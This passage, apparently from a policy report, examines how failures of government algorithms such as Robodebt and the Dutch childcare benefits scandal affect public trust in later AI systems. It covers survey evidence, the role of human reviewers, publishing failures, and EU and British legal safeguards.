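The public inquiry into Robodebt may explain Australia's result, if it reassured people that someone would eventually hold the government to account. But Australians may simply have liked the government that replaced the one responsible for the scheme, which would explain the result equally well. The survey has no question that could distinguish between these explanations.

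### Trusting people and trusting countries

People who trust their government tend to expect more of its AI, but this pattern does not hold when countries are compared. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time*, Norway and Iceland are two of the eight member countries where a majority trusts the national government, yet both are in the group most sceptical of AI. Korea and Switzerland also have trusting majorities, but they are among the most positive about AI.

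An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose that 70% of people in country A trust their government, and that 40% of those who trust it and 20% of the rest are optimistic about its AI. The share of optimists is

(0.7 × 40%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 34%.

In country B, only 30% trust the government, but people of both kinds are keener on AI, so 60% of those who trust it and 40% of the rest are optimistic. The share of optimists is then

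(0.3 × 60%) + (0.7 × 40%) = 46%.

In each country, trusting people are 20 points more likely to be optimistic, but the less trusting country has more optimists, so something that affects everyone in a country must also matter. The OECD suggests experiences with digital public services and cultural attitudes to new technology. People who already get good service from officials might also see less to gain from AI.

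The example also suggests how much a scandal could reduce optimism about government AI by lowering trust in government. If trust in country A fell from 70% to 60%, and the people who lost trust became as pessimistic as others who lacked it, the share of optimists would fall by only 2 points, from 34% to 32%. A scandal could still do more damage by directly changing what people think of algorithms.

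The estimate of even that small effect assumes that trust in government causes optimism about AI, but some of the link probably comes from a general mood. Some respondents may think well of whatever their government attempts. People who expected their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more AI outcomes, on average, than similar people who did not. The difference was only 0.25 for people who expected agencies to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, although data handling is far more relevant to AI than emissions are.

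### How Dutch trust fell from 69% to 29%

For *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, Snel, Engbersen and colleagues surveyed people in the Netherlands repeatedly. They found that 69% trusted the government at the start of the pandemic, but only 29% did a year and a half later. Between those two measurements, a parliamentary committee published its findings on the childcare benefits scandal, and the cabinet resigned. The timing alone does not show how much of the 40-point drop the scandal caused.

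Much of the fall, however, came from an unusually high starting point. The Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP) reported that trust in politics had risen sharply when the pandemic began and was still well above its earlier level in October 2020. People often rally behind their government in an emergency, and the effect wears off. If 50% would have trusted the government in an ordinary year (an invented figure), 19 of the 40 points would reflect the end of a temporary rise, and the other 21 would reflect the scandal together with everything else that happened.

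Much else happened as well. After the election in March 2021, the parties took months to form a coalition. In an Ipsos poll reported by DutchNews.nl (2021), 72% of people said the delay had reduced their confidence in national politics. EUobserver's *Trust in Dutch government drops, but not for Rutte* describes the resignation of two ministers over the evacuation from Afghanistan and a housing shortage that led an estimated 15,000 people to protest in Amsterdam. *Bouwen aan vertrouwen* (2023), by the Raad voor het Openbaar Bestuur, which advises the government on public administration, names the benefits scandal as one of several catalysts, which also include the pandemic and the consequences of gas extraction in Groningen.

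The timing also fits the scandal poorly. Leiden University (2021) described a closely related project, which collected data in April, July and November 2020 and in March and September 2021. The researchers reported a pronounced decline between the last two rounds. By March, the committee's report was three months old, and the cabinet had resigned over the scandal two months earlier, staying on only as a caretaker. An immediate reaction would have shown up by the March round, though a delayed one is possible. Mark Rutte, who had led that cabinet, won the March election, and according to EUobserver the loss of trust did not seem to extend to him.

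Later figures don't suggest a lasting loss of faith in the civil service either. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* reports that 21% of people trusted politicians in 2025, the lowest share since the survey began in 2012. But 47% trusted civil servants, and confidence in them had been rising. Civil servants ran the benefits system and its algorithm, so if the scandal had made people distrust the administration, trust in civil servants should have fallen at least as much as trust in politicians. However, the question covers all civil servants, and people may trust them in general while distrusting the tax authority.

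Comparing the Netherlands with other countries should help remove influences they share, such as the pandemic, but the result depends heavily on which countries are chosen.

| Share who trust the national government | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 49% | 44% | about 39% |
| Belgium | 32% | 47% | 41% |
| Australia | 38% | 46% | 51% |
| Average of 18 OECD countries | 43% | 41% | 43% |

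The Dutch figures for 2021 and 2023 come from OECD (2024), and the 2025 figure is inferred from the OECD's finding that trust fell by the same amount again. The Belgian figures come from OECD (2026). Between 2021 and 2023, Dutch trust fell by 5 points, about 3 more than the average, while Belgian trust rose by 15, a difference of 20 points between the two countries. Most of that difference comes from whatever raised trust in Belgium, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the benefits scandal. The scandal had also been national news for about two years by the first of these surveys, so none of the figures shows what Dutch people thought beforehand.

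In Australia, trust rose during the years when the Royal Commission was exposing Robodebt. The OECD's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions in Australia* puts it at 46% in late 2023, a few months after the commission's report. This doesn't show that the inquiry caused the rise, just as the Dutch figures don't show that the benefits scandal caused the whole fall there. Australians had changed their government in 2022, so people surveyed in 2023 were no longer rating the politicians who had run the scheme.

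Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2021, the OECD recorded 49% trust in the Netherlands, while the pandemic study's final figure, from the same year, was 29%. The OECD counted everyone who answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, while the pandemic study asked whether people had trust or much trust. A change of question between two surveys could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a scandal.

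### Trust in AI and trust in the agencies that use it

Australians look less trusting in surveys about AI in general. A 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* (2025) reports that only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI, a smaller share than in most countries, although half used it regularly. KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a figure of 33% for the Netherlands. Of the Dutch respondents, 49% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but 46% accepted or approved of it.

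Low trust in both countries fits the idea that a government scandal spreads distrust to AI of every kind. But if Robodebt had caused Australia's low trust, Australians should be even warier of AI in government, which is closer to Robodebt than a chatbot is. The OECD survey shows no sign of that. Part of the contrast between the two surveys may come from which countries they covered. KPMG's study included more countries outside the OECD, and people in poorer countries tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. Australia could therefore rank low in KPMG's study and high in the OECD's even if Australians felt the same about both uses.

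A survey by the Australian privacy regulator avoids this problem because it compares organisations within one country. Only 4% of respondents trusted AI companies, while federal government agencies were among the most trusted organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls*. Years after Robodebt, Australians apparently trusted the kind of organisation that ran it far more than they trusted AI companies. However, the survey was about privacy, and a person can trust an agency to keep data safe without trusting it to calculate a debt correctly.

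Melbourne Business School reports that 83% of Australians in the KPMG study said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if there were assurances, such as adherence to international standards. Such answers are easy to give and don't commit respondents to anything. In the same study, 90% of Australians were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Reforms made in response to Robodebt are very unlikely to have restored trust among people who don't know about them.

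### Distrust without a failure

AI can lower trust in an institution even when nobody mentions a mistake. For *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (2023), Collins and Jones asked Americans between July 2020 and April 2021 how much they trusted the people in charge of various institutions "to do what is best for society". Some people, chosen at random, rated an institution such as the police, and others rated police that "use Artificial Intelligence systems". Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and several hundred people answered each version of the question.

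| Institution | Trust with no mention of AI | Trust when it uses AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Mentioning AI shifted ratings of the police from mild trust to mild distrust. Longoni and colleagues' largest result was a 1.50-point gap in trust in the police. If mentioning AI lowers that trust by 0.80 points when nothing has gone wrong, roughly half of the gap might have existed without any failure. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so this is only a rough guide.

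Some of the distrust was not specific to AI. Collins and Jones found that Americans tended to lose trust in institutions that adopted something new, with AI generally among the worst cases. Training employees to recognise their own unconscious prejudices lowered trust in companies to 3.29, slightly below the figure for AI. It also lowered trust in the police, though less than AI did.

Government agencies were the exception, with a small but statistically significant rise. Collins and Jones call the rise puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. People who think officials are incompetent or biased could see a computer as an improvement. "Government agencies" is also vague, and a respondent may have thought of weather forecasts rather than fraud checks.

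If the result holds for benefit offices, Longoni and colleagues are more likely to have measured a real spillover, because an existing low opinion of government AI would then explain less of the gap in their benefits studies. But the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues pooled show some aversion to AI in social welfare, which is evidence against the result holding there. People can also trust those who run an agency without expecting its algorithm to decide a benefit correctly. Collins and Jones finished their survey before ChatGPT appeared, and Americans may answer differently now.

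### Questions about welfare and about past failures

People's answers about AI in welfare depend on whether the question is about the technology or the government's judgement. In the OECD's 2024 survey on social protection, more people thought that using AI to process applications for social programmes was good for users than thought it was bad. But just 44% were confident that AI would be used to assess benefit applications only when this was safe and trustworthy. More people distrusted the government with data collected through digital tools and AI (37%) than trusted it (32%). Many people seem to accept automated help with claims but doubt that the government will know when not to use it. That doubt could come from Robodebt and the Dutch scandal or from a general suspicion of government.

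The OECD's questions on AI do not mention any past failure, while the BCS poll of 2020 may have reminded people of the exam grades. A pollster could measure the effect of such a reminder by giving it to a random half of the sample, but this would not measure the effect of the scandal itself. For example, if everyone in Australia already had Robodebt in mind, a reminder would not change their answers, even if the scheme had destroyed most of their trust.

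National surveys also include very few of the people the failures harmed. The nearly 35,000 parents who were falsely accused make up about one in 400 Dutch adults, so a survey of 1,000 people would include two or three of them. Robodebt affected about 2% of Australian adults, or about 20 people in a survey of that size, and an estimate based on 20 people could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction. Even if a scandal left every victim unwilling to deal with a government computer again, the national average would barely change.

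The nearest substitute for data on the victims themselves is data on people who resemble them. In the OECD survey, 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination and 37% of those who felt financially insecure were not confident about any of the AI outcomes, compared with 35% of all respondents. These differences are small, but many people in these groups will never have claimed a benefit. The gap between education groups was larger, with 42% of people with little formal education not confident about any of the outcomes, compared with 28% of the highly educated.

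The people most affected by a failed algorithm may also be the hardest to survey. Most of the OECD's national surveys took place online, with quotas to match the sample to the population on traits such as age. Quotas cannot correct for everything that makes someone join an online survey panel. A person who lost thousands of euros after an agency matched their data may be less willing to share more data with a stranger. If so, the surveys understate distrust among the people with the most reason for it.

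### Measuring opinion before the next failure

A convincing survey of spillover would ask the same people about several systems, before and after a failure. Most research on attitudes to AI has a different design. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers 251 studies, of which nearly 60% used surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. Only 21 concerned public administration. The review has no category for studies that measured opinion before and after a failure, though some of the surveys may have done this. CDEI's polls from before and after England's exam results come close to the design needed, but they asked about algorithms in general. The Dutch researchers tracked opinion through a scandal, but they asked about trust in government.

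Such a survey would also have to be large. Suppose half the population accepts a certain kind of system and a scandal lowers that share by 3 points. A pollster who draws a new sample each time needs about 4,400 people before the scandal and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 1,000 people in each round, the smallest drop the pollster can reliably detect is about 6 points. Adding a second country for comparison brings in the uncertainty of two more samples and raises the smallest detectable effect to about 9 points. Many ordinary surveys would therefore miss a change as small as the 4-point rise in opposition that CDEI found. Questioning the same people each time would help, because their earlier views would account for much of the variation in their later ones.

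Repeated surveys now give researchers a better starting point for studying future failures. CDEI has run at least four waves of a British survey on attitudes to data and AI, and the OECD has baseline answers from 33 countries. If a fraud-detection model causes a scandal in one of those countries before the OECD next asks its six questions, researchers can compare the change there with changes elsewhere. They would learn more if the OECD also asked separately about using AI to check benefit claims, read medical scans and book appointments. A drop in acceptance of all three uses would point to a general loss of faith in government AI, while a drop for benefit claims alone would mean that people distrusted only systems like the one that failed.

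## Legitimacy and the oversight of later systems

A decision or institution is legitimate when people have reason to accept it, even if the outcome goes against them. A poll can measure how many people accept a government algorithm, but people sometimes accept a harmful system or refuse a sound one. After a scandal, a government can try to change what people think of its next system, or it can give them better reasons to accept it. Officials usually hope a remedy will do both, but several common remedies seem to do only one.

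### Having a say, fair procedure and good results

Political scientists often distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated "input" legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in what government does, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between the two, including whether officials follow the law, explain themselves and correct mistakes. One source can partly make up for another. Few people have a say in how the tax office calculates their bill, but most accept it because it is usually right and they can appeal when it isn't.

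The failed systems damaged all three. Arkansas did not properly notify the public before its algorithm cut people's care hours, so those who depended on the care had no real chance to object. Michigan treated people who did not answer a questionnaire as guilty, which was unfair even to the few it had accused correctly. Robodebt billed people for money they did not owe and broke the Social Security Act, which elected legislators had passed.

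What a government needs to offer with a later system depends on which source of legitimacy the earlier failure damaged. Evidence of accuracy is a good answer to people who fear another wrong bill, but it does little for people who object that they weren't consulted. Amsterdam offered its Participation Council a fairer model and a careful procedure, but no power to stop the project.

Citizens also judge legitimacy by different standards. In *Does identity matter in legitimacy judgments on algorithmic governance?*, Karpa and Gritsenko ran an experiment on automated asylum decisions with 2,040 people in Finland. Participants' judgements depended strongly on their party identity, and they objected strongly to design features that violated their own side's moral expectations. A safeguard that reassures one party's voters could therefore alarm another's. Asylum is unusually divisive, so party identity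 probably matters less for passport renewals.

### Promises of ethical design

The easiest remedy is to promise that the next system will be lawful and ethical. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, tested such promises in two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read about three federal projects that would use AI to spot damaged roads, predict tax fraud and track crowds through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had doubts about privacy and that it was not always clear how such programs reached a decision.

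The first experiment varied three further pieces of information. Some participants read that independent data lawyers would supervise the projects. Some read that decisions must be fully explainable and that the government could not use AI to catch minor mistakes. The text also said that the government had gathered the data, said that private firms had supplied it anonymously, or did not mention its source. Combining these gave 12 groups. The second experiment had eight groups and varied promises of human review, checks for discrimination and secure records of who had looked at the data.

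The promises made little difference. Those about fairness and security may have had a slight positive effect in the second experiment, but the effect was not reliable. Existing attitudes predicted people's responses much better. People who worried about privacy trusted and supported the projects less and were less willing to share data. One participant, who had lost benefits after a computer mixed up a date with their mother's, wrote that "often automatic processes make you guilty until proven innocent".

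Participants had good reason not to be swayed by the promises, since they could not check any of them. Real safeguards could still prevent harm without changing anyone's opinion. For example, a lawyer with the power to stop Robodebt would have been worth having even if no claimant knew about her. Kleizen and colleagues similarly suggest that ethical guidelines may be most useful for preventing further breaches of trust, and that agencies should not expect support to rise quickly.

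Their interviews also suggest that non-governmental organisations judge projects by their general idea of how government AI works, drawing on past scandals, whereas governments generally believed that they could make a particular project trustworthy through its design. Organised opponents have helped to stop several systems, so their views may matter more than average opinion in a poll. The researchers listed the measurable effect of scandals, including foreign ones, as an open question.

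### The agency behind the system

Trust in a new system also depends on who runs it. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,198 Americans about a police AI tool. Participants read that either the local sheriff or the FBI used the tool, either to predict where crime would occur or to look for misconduct by officers. Some also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use it fully.

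On a five-point scale, people's trust that the agency would use the tool responsibly was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI. Support for the plan hardly differed, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly toward opposition. The tool's purpose made no overall difference. These results fit the idea that people can distrust an institution more than a technology. They may also reflect American politics, because Republicans strongly preferred the sheriff and strong Democrats did not.

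The statement about missing expertise had no detectable effect, which is worrying because an agency that does not understand its tool is more likely to misuse it. The statement may have added little because every version already warned that the tool might make errors and invade privacy. But if the result holds generally, an agency that hires skilled staff will prevent more mistakes and get no credit for it until something goes wrong elsewhere.

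### Being able to understand, reverse and challenge a decision

People may care more about what they can do when a decision is wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each read three short descriptions, one each on taxes, welfare and bail, in which either officials did the work as they do now or AI did part of it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. Most of the AI versions added a drawback: the state would become dependent on the system, people could not fully challenge its decisions, or nobody could properly see how it reached them.

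Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7.

| What participants read about | Sense of losing control | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 4.14 | 3.21 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.5 | 3.71 |
| AI with benefits, hard to reverse | 5.43 | below 3.21 |
| AI with benefits, hard to challenge | 5.36 | below 3.21 |
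| AI with benefits, hard to understand | 5.43 | below 3.21 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust, but people felt less in control even when they read about no drawbacks. Any one drawback outweighed the benefits, and between 66% and 71% of the people who read about one wanted the state to use less AI. In terms of the three sources, good results did not make up for a poor procedure. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which efficiency encourages governments to use AI more widely and so makes its drawbacks more visible.

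The comparison with officials is not quite fair. The version with human officials described the current service without any improvement, so the higher trust in the AI version may be a response to better service rather than to AI. No one read about an official whose decisions could not be challenged, which might have been just as unpopular.

The bigger gap for an agency choosing a remedy is that participants were not told in any version that they *could* challenge the AI. The experiment shows that people dislike being told they cannot object, but a new right of appeal might not restore their trust. The Belgian results suggest that simply announcing one would do little.

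Appeals can prevent harm, whatever people think of them, if someone can change the result. A reviewer of an Australian aged-care assessment can only run the same tool again, which corrects a wrongly entered answer but not a bad rule. Explanations can also prevent harm. A Robodebt letter that showed the averaging fortnight by fortnight would have let many recipients spot the mistake themselves.

Explaining a decision may also do more for trust than making the algorithm accessible. It did in an experiment about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, but the effects differed between the two situations, so an agency could not count on them. Access is still useful because journalists and lawyers can find faults that most claimants would miss.

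### Whether an algorithm takes the blame

Fair procedure requires that someone answer for mistakes. The drunk-driving experiments give little support to legal scholars' worry that officials will use algorithms to escape blame. Participants did blame the algorithm when a judge followed its bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less. The blame they assigned to a judge who overruled a correct algorithm did not clearly differ from the blame they assigned to one who followed a wrong one.

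In the follow-up with 1,423 people, participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied on personal judgement. Those who thought so blamed the judge more. This is weak evidence about the cause of blame, because following the algorithm did not clearly raise blame overall in that sample, but it suggests that the public expects an official to do more than pass on a score.

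Officials may not realise how little an algorithm protects them from blame. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from a risk score made judges about 50% more likely to decide leniently in borderline bail cases. The researcher who found this thinks judges expected to be blamed less for following the recommendation. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that they would be unlikely to go against an AI system's warning that a pupil might be suicidal, because of the possible liability.

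Blaming officials keeps someone accountable, but it can also push them to err on the side of harshness. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant may end up in the news, while nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. The experiments tested only mistaken releases. Officials in benefit offices may feel similar pressure, since a missed fraud can become a scandal while a needless investigation usually stays private. The Dutch and Australian cases became public only after years of complaints.

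### What a human reviewer adds

Governments often promise that a person will check the algorithm's work. In Longoni and colleagues' study, putting a person in charge removed the gap in expected errors between the second algorithm and an employee. In the Belgian study, a promise of human review made little difference. The results may differ because Longoni's comparison group read that the algorithm would decide alone. The Belgian text left this open, and many readers may have assumed civil servants would be involved. Human review may therefore reassure people mainly when the alternative is full automation.

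Reviewers can accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, or reject it too readily, which is called algorithm aversion. Psychologists have repeatedly found automation bias in aviation and health care, but studies of public decisions have given mixed results on how often officials simply defer to the machine.

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or an expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first study, with 605 people, or in the second, with 904.

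The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority often stereotyped negatively. The researchers call this selective adherence. It happened with the expert's advice too, so the algorithm did not cause the prejudice. But selective adherence by reviewers can make the outcomes of a fair model unfair. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 people in each of two groups, and reviewers clear 40% of those in the majority but only 20% of those in the minority. Then 30 people in the majority and 40 in the minority remain wrongly flagged.

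The third study, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, again found no sign of automation bias. This time it found no sign of selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. If so, one system's failure had a useful spillover, making the people who supervise other systems more careful.

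But the third study differed from the earlier ones in its participants as well as its date. Civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants even before the scandal, or may have answered cautiously because the subject was then in the news. The student-grant agency took a long time to drop its own risk profile, which suggests that any new awareness did not quickly reach every office.

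Some reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare it with the caller's account and other records. The paper also cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on automated advice, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it.

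The Dutch and Michigan agencies could both truthfully have told the public that people were involved in their decisions. But the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims could not see why the model had given a claim a high score, and the law they applied was itself harsh. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings in which staff had played some part were still wrong.

A weak reviewer can even leave more errors uncorrected than no reviewer, if the promise of review discourages appeals. Suppose that a model wrongly flags 100 people, and that without any review 40% of them appeal and win. That leaves 60 uncorrected errors. Now add a hurried reviewer who catches 10 of the 100. If the other 90 people trust the review, so that only 20% of them appeal, 18 more get a correction and

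100 − 10 − 18 = 72

errors remain. With these appeal rates, the reviewer would have to catch more than a quarter of the errors to do any good. The numbers are invented, and no study described here has measured whether review reduces appeals. An agency can measure the other half of the problem by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they find. The share of scores that reviewers overrule is a poorer guide, since they may be overruling the correct ones.

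### Distrust as a reasonable response

All these remedies treat distrust as something to overcome. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argues that people distrust such systems largely because the systems are built on distrust of people. A fraud model sorts claimants by how far the agency should trust them. If the agency cares mainly about missed fraud, it will set the model to flag more people, including more honest ones, who then have good reason to fear it however accurate it is overall.

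The argument rests on how an agency chooses the score above which it investigates. In theory, it should investigate when the expected cost of missing a fraud exceeds the expected cost of bothering an honest person. If *M* is the cost of a missed fraud and *W* the cost of a wrongful investigation, that happens when the chance of fraud is above

*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

Suppose that a missed fraud costs €4,500 and the agency counts only €500 of staff time as the cost of a wrongful investigation, *W*. It will investigate anyone with more than a 10% chance of fraud, and about nine in ten people just above that threshold will be honest. If it also counts €4,000 for the distress and lost income of the person investigated, *W* rises to €4,500 and the threshold rises to 50%. The same model would then flag far fewer honest people.

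Several things can make the problem worse. Developers who believe that fraud is common may take many flags as proof that the model works. A low rating from one system may count against a person elsewhere, as when an employer or landlord uses a credit score. And a rejected loan applicant cannot show that they would have repaid, so the lender cannot learn from that mistake.

Knowles and colleagues add that people resent an unjust accusation and may come to hold it against AI in general. One system's failure could therefore affect how people see a later system even if they don't think all algorithms are alike. A falsely accused claimant may know that the next model has a different builder and still expect it to treat her as a suspect.

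The proposed remedy is "humble trust". An agency would look for evidence in a person's favour, especially for people with unusual lives whose records fit the system badly. It would decide some borderline cases at random to find out whether the people it had been rejecting were reliable. It would also give more weight to the harm of a wrong accusation and pass uncertain cases to a person. These steps could prevent harm even if the theory about public distrust is mistaken. They cost money, and flagging fewer honest people with the same model means missing more fraud.

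The theory that public distrust comes mainly from fear of false accusation needs testing. In Coulombe's large Canadian experiment, people reacted equally badly whether AI accused the innocent or missed the guilty. If the theory were right, they should have reacted worse to false accusations. But most Canadians probably don't expect a fraud model to flag them, and the theory may still describe the minority who do.

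### What excessive distrust costs

Distrust can also harm the people it is supposed to protect, if they stop claiming money they are entitled to. Consider a parent who could receive €3,000 in childcare benefit and fears a false accusation that would cost €30,000. Judged by money alone, claiming is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an accusation is below

€3,000 ÷ €30,000 = 10%.

If the true chance of a wrongful accusation is 1%, a parent who has read about the scandal and estimates it at 15% will lose out by not claiming. If the law limits the damage from a mistake to €3,000, claiming remains worthwhile even for a parent who still distrusts the system and thinks an accusation very likely. Softer penalties would help nervous claimants more reliably than a campaign to persuade them that the algorithm is good.

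It is uncertain how many people don't apply for benefits because an algorithm is involved. People who read Longoni and colleagues' stories about algorithms said they would be less willing to apply, but nobody tracked whether they actually applied for benefits. An agency could measure whether claims among eligible people fall after it introduces a model, and compare the change with that in similar areas that still use caseworkers. Counting complaints would miss the problem, because people who never apply have no decision to complain about.

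Excessive distrust can also block useful systems, such as the algorithm that Hans de Zwart suggested for finding people who haven't claimed the welfare they are entitled to. If the public or its representatives rejected every welfare algorithm after a scandal, some of the poorest people would lose out. Abandoning a fraud model also does harm if the alternative is biased caseworkers, as in Amsterdam.

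These drawbacks are a reason to be selective about which systems to distrust. The case for distrust is strongest when a system looks for suspects and a mistake is harmful and hard to undo. It is much weaker when a mistake means that someone gets an unnecessary letter about a benefit they already receive. But the American respondents in the police experiment did not distinguish between two very different uses of AI, so the public may not make this distinction without help.

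### Whether to publish failures

An agency that discovers a fault in a system must decide whether to disclose it. Longoni and colleagues' experiments suggest that publicity could spread distrust to systems that work. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026), a case study in an information systems journal, nevertheless recommends "radical honesty" as one of six approaches that support trust, along with rigorous testing and human discretion. It contrasts these approaches with a widely distrusted Australian government system. A case study cannot separate the effect of honesty from that of the other five approaches.

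The effect should depend on whether people hear about the systems that passed. In the earlier invented example, where 40% of systems are flawed under weak checks and 10% under good ones, hearing of one failure raised the estimated chance that the next system is flawed from 25% to 34%. But if the government publishes test results for all 20 of its systems and two are flawed, a sensible reader will conclude that the checks are almost certainly good, and the estimate falls to about 10%.

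Publishing two failures can therefore reassure people, because the same report shows 18 successes. If eight of the 20 had failed, the figure would rise to about 40%, and people would be right to lose trust. This reassurance depends on people believing the tests, which is more likely if somebody outside the agency runs them. Readers may also remember the two failures and forget the rest. None of the experiments described so far tested an agency that published its own complete record.

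A stronger reason to publish is that other agencies can use the information. A clear public account of how Michigan's software averaged wages might have prevented Robodebt's similar mistake. To help other agencies, the report has to reach the people who design and buy their systems. It would be worth publishing even if it lowered public trust for a while.

Agencies have reasons to withhold information, so voluntary disclosure tends to be incomplete. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, for example, omits the pilot results.

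### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act turns several of these remedies into legal duties. With some exceptions, it classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, when schools use it to grade students, and when police or courts use it to assess the risk of reoffending. Organisations that build such systems must manage their risks, check their data and make human oversight possible.

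Under the EU AI Act, a public body that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs, register its use and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Before first use, the body must assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed and what the body will do if that happens. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

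These duties address much of what went wrong in the Dutch case, but their effect depends on how well they are carried out. The article on human oversight mentions automation bias and requires builders to help reviewers stay aware of it. A reviewer who knows about the bias but has three minutes for each file may still do little more than approve the score. The Act also would not cover another system like Robodebt, because such a system would not count as AI.

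In summer 2026, an amendment to the EU AI Act gave public bodies more time to meet its high-risk duties, moving the deadline for most of them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The amendment postponed the requirements for risk management, data and human oversight without changing them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

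| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about certain uses of AI, such as when they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for listed high-risk uses, including benefits, exams and reoffending |
| August 2028 | Duties for the remaining high-risk systems |

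The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Older systems may have longer, since the version adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

Opinions differ on what the extra time is for. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy professor Philip Haynes describes the amendment as part of a debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. The amendment also simplified some duties for smaller organisations and extended the bans to harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes made without consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has gained time without fixing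 this.

The delay could damage trust. A city could introduce a fraud model in early 2027, before it has to assess the effects on people's rights. If the model then failed, many people would probably conclude that the AI Act did not work, although its main protections had not yet taken effect. The city could choose to do the assessment early. Cities should also be careful when adapting products they have bought, because Mills points out that an organisation that uses someone else's system for a new, high-risk purpose also takes on the builder's duties. This could apply to an office that set up a general chatbot to sort benefit claims.

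### British law

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies mainly on data protection, equality and administrative law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened restrictions on significant decisions made entirely by computer, though tighter limits apply where they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and get a person to intervene.

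The British safeguards apply whatever technique a system uses, so they would cover an automatic debt notice like Robodebt's as well as a decision by a trained model. EU data protection law also covers both. The main difference is that the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to examine a high-risk system before they use it, while the British safeguards mostly help a person after the decision.

Other British rules require some work in advance. Public authorities must consider how their policies affect equality. In August 2020, two days before England's exam results came out, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Central government departments are also supposed to publish records of their important algorithms, but this is government policy, not a statutory duty.

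The British safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no person had a meaningful part in the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, says that its staff make the final decision on benefit advances that its model has flagged. The safeguards should still apply if this review is a formality, but a claimant has no easy way to find out whether it was.
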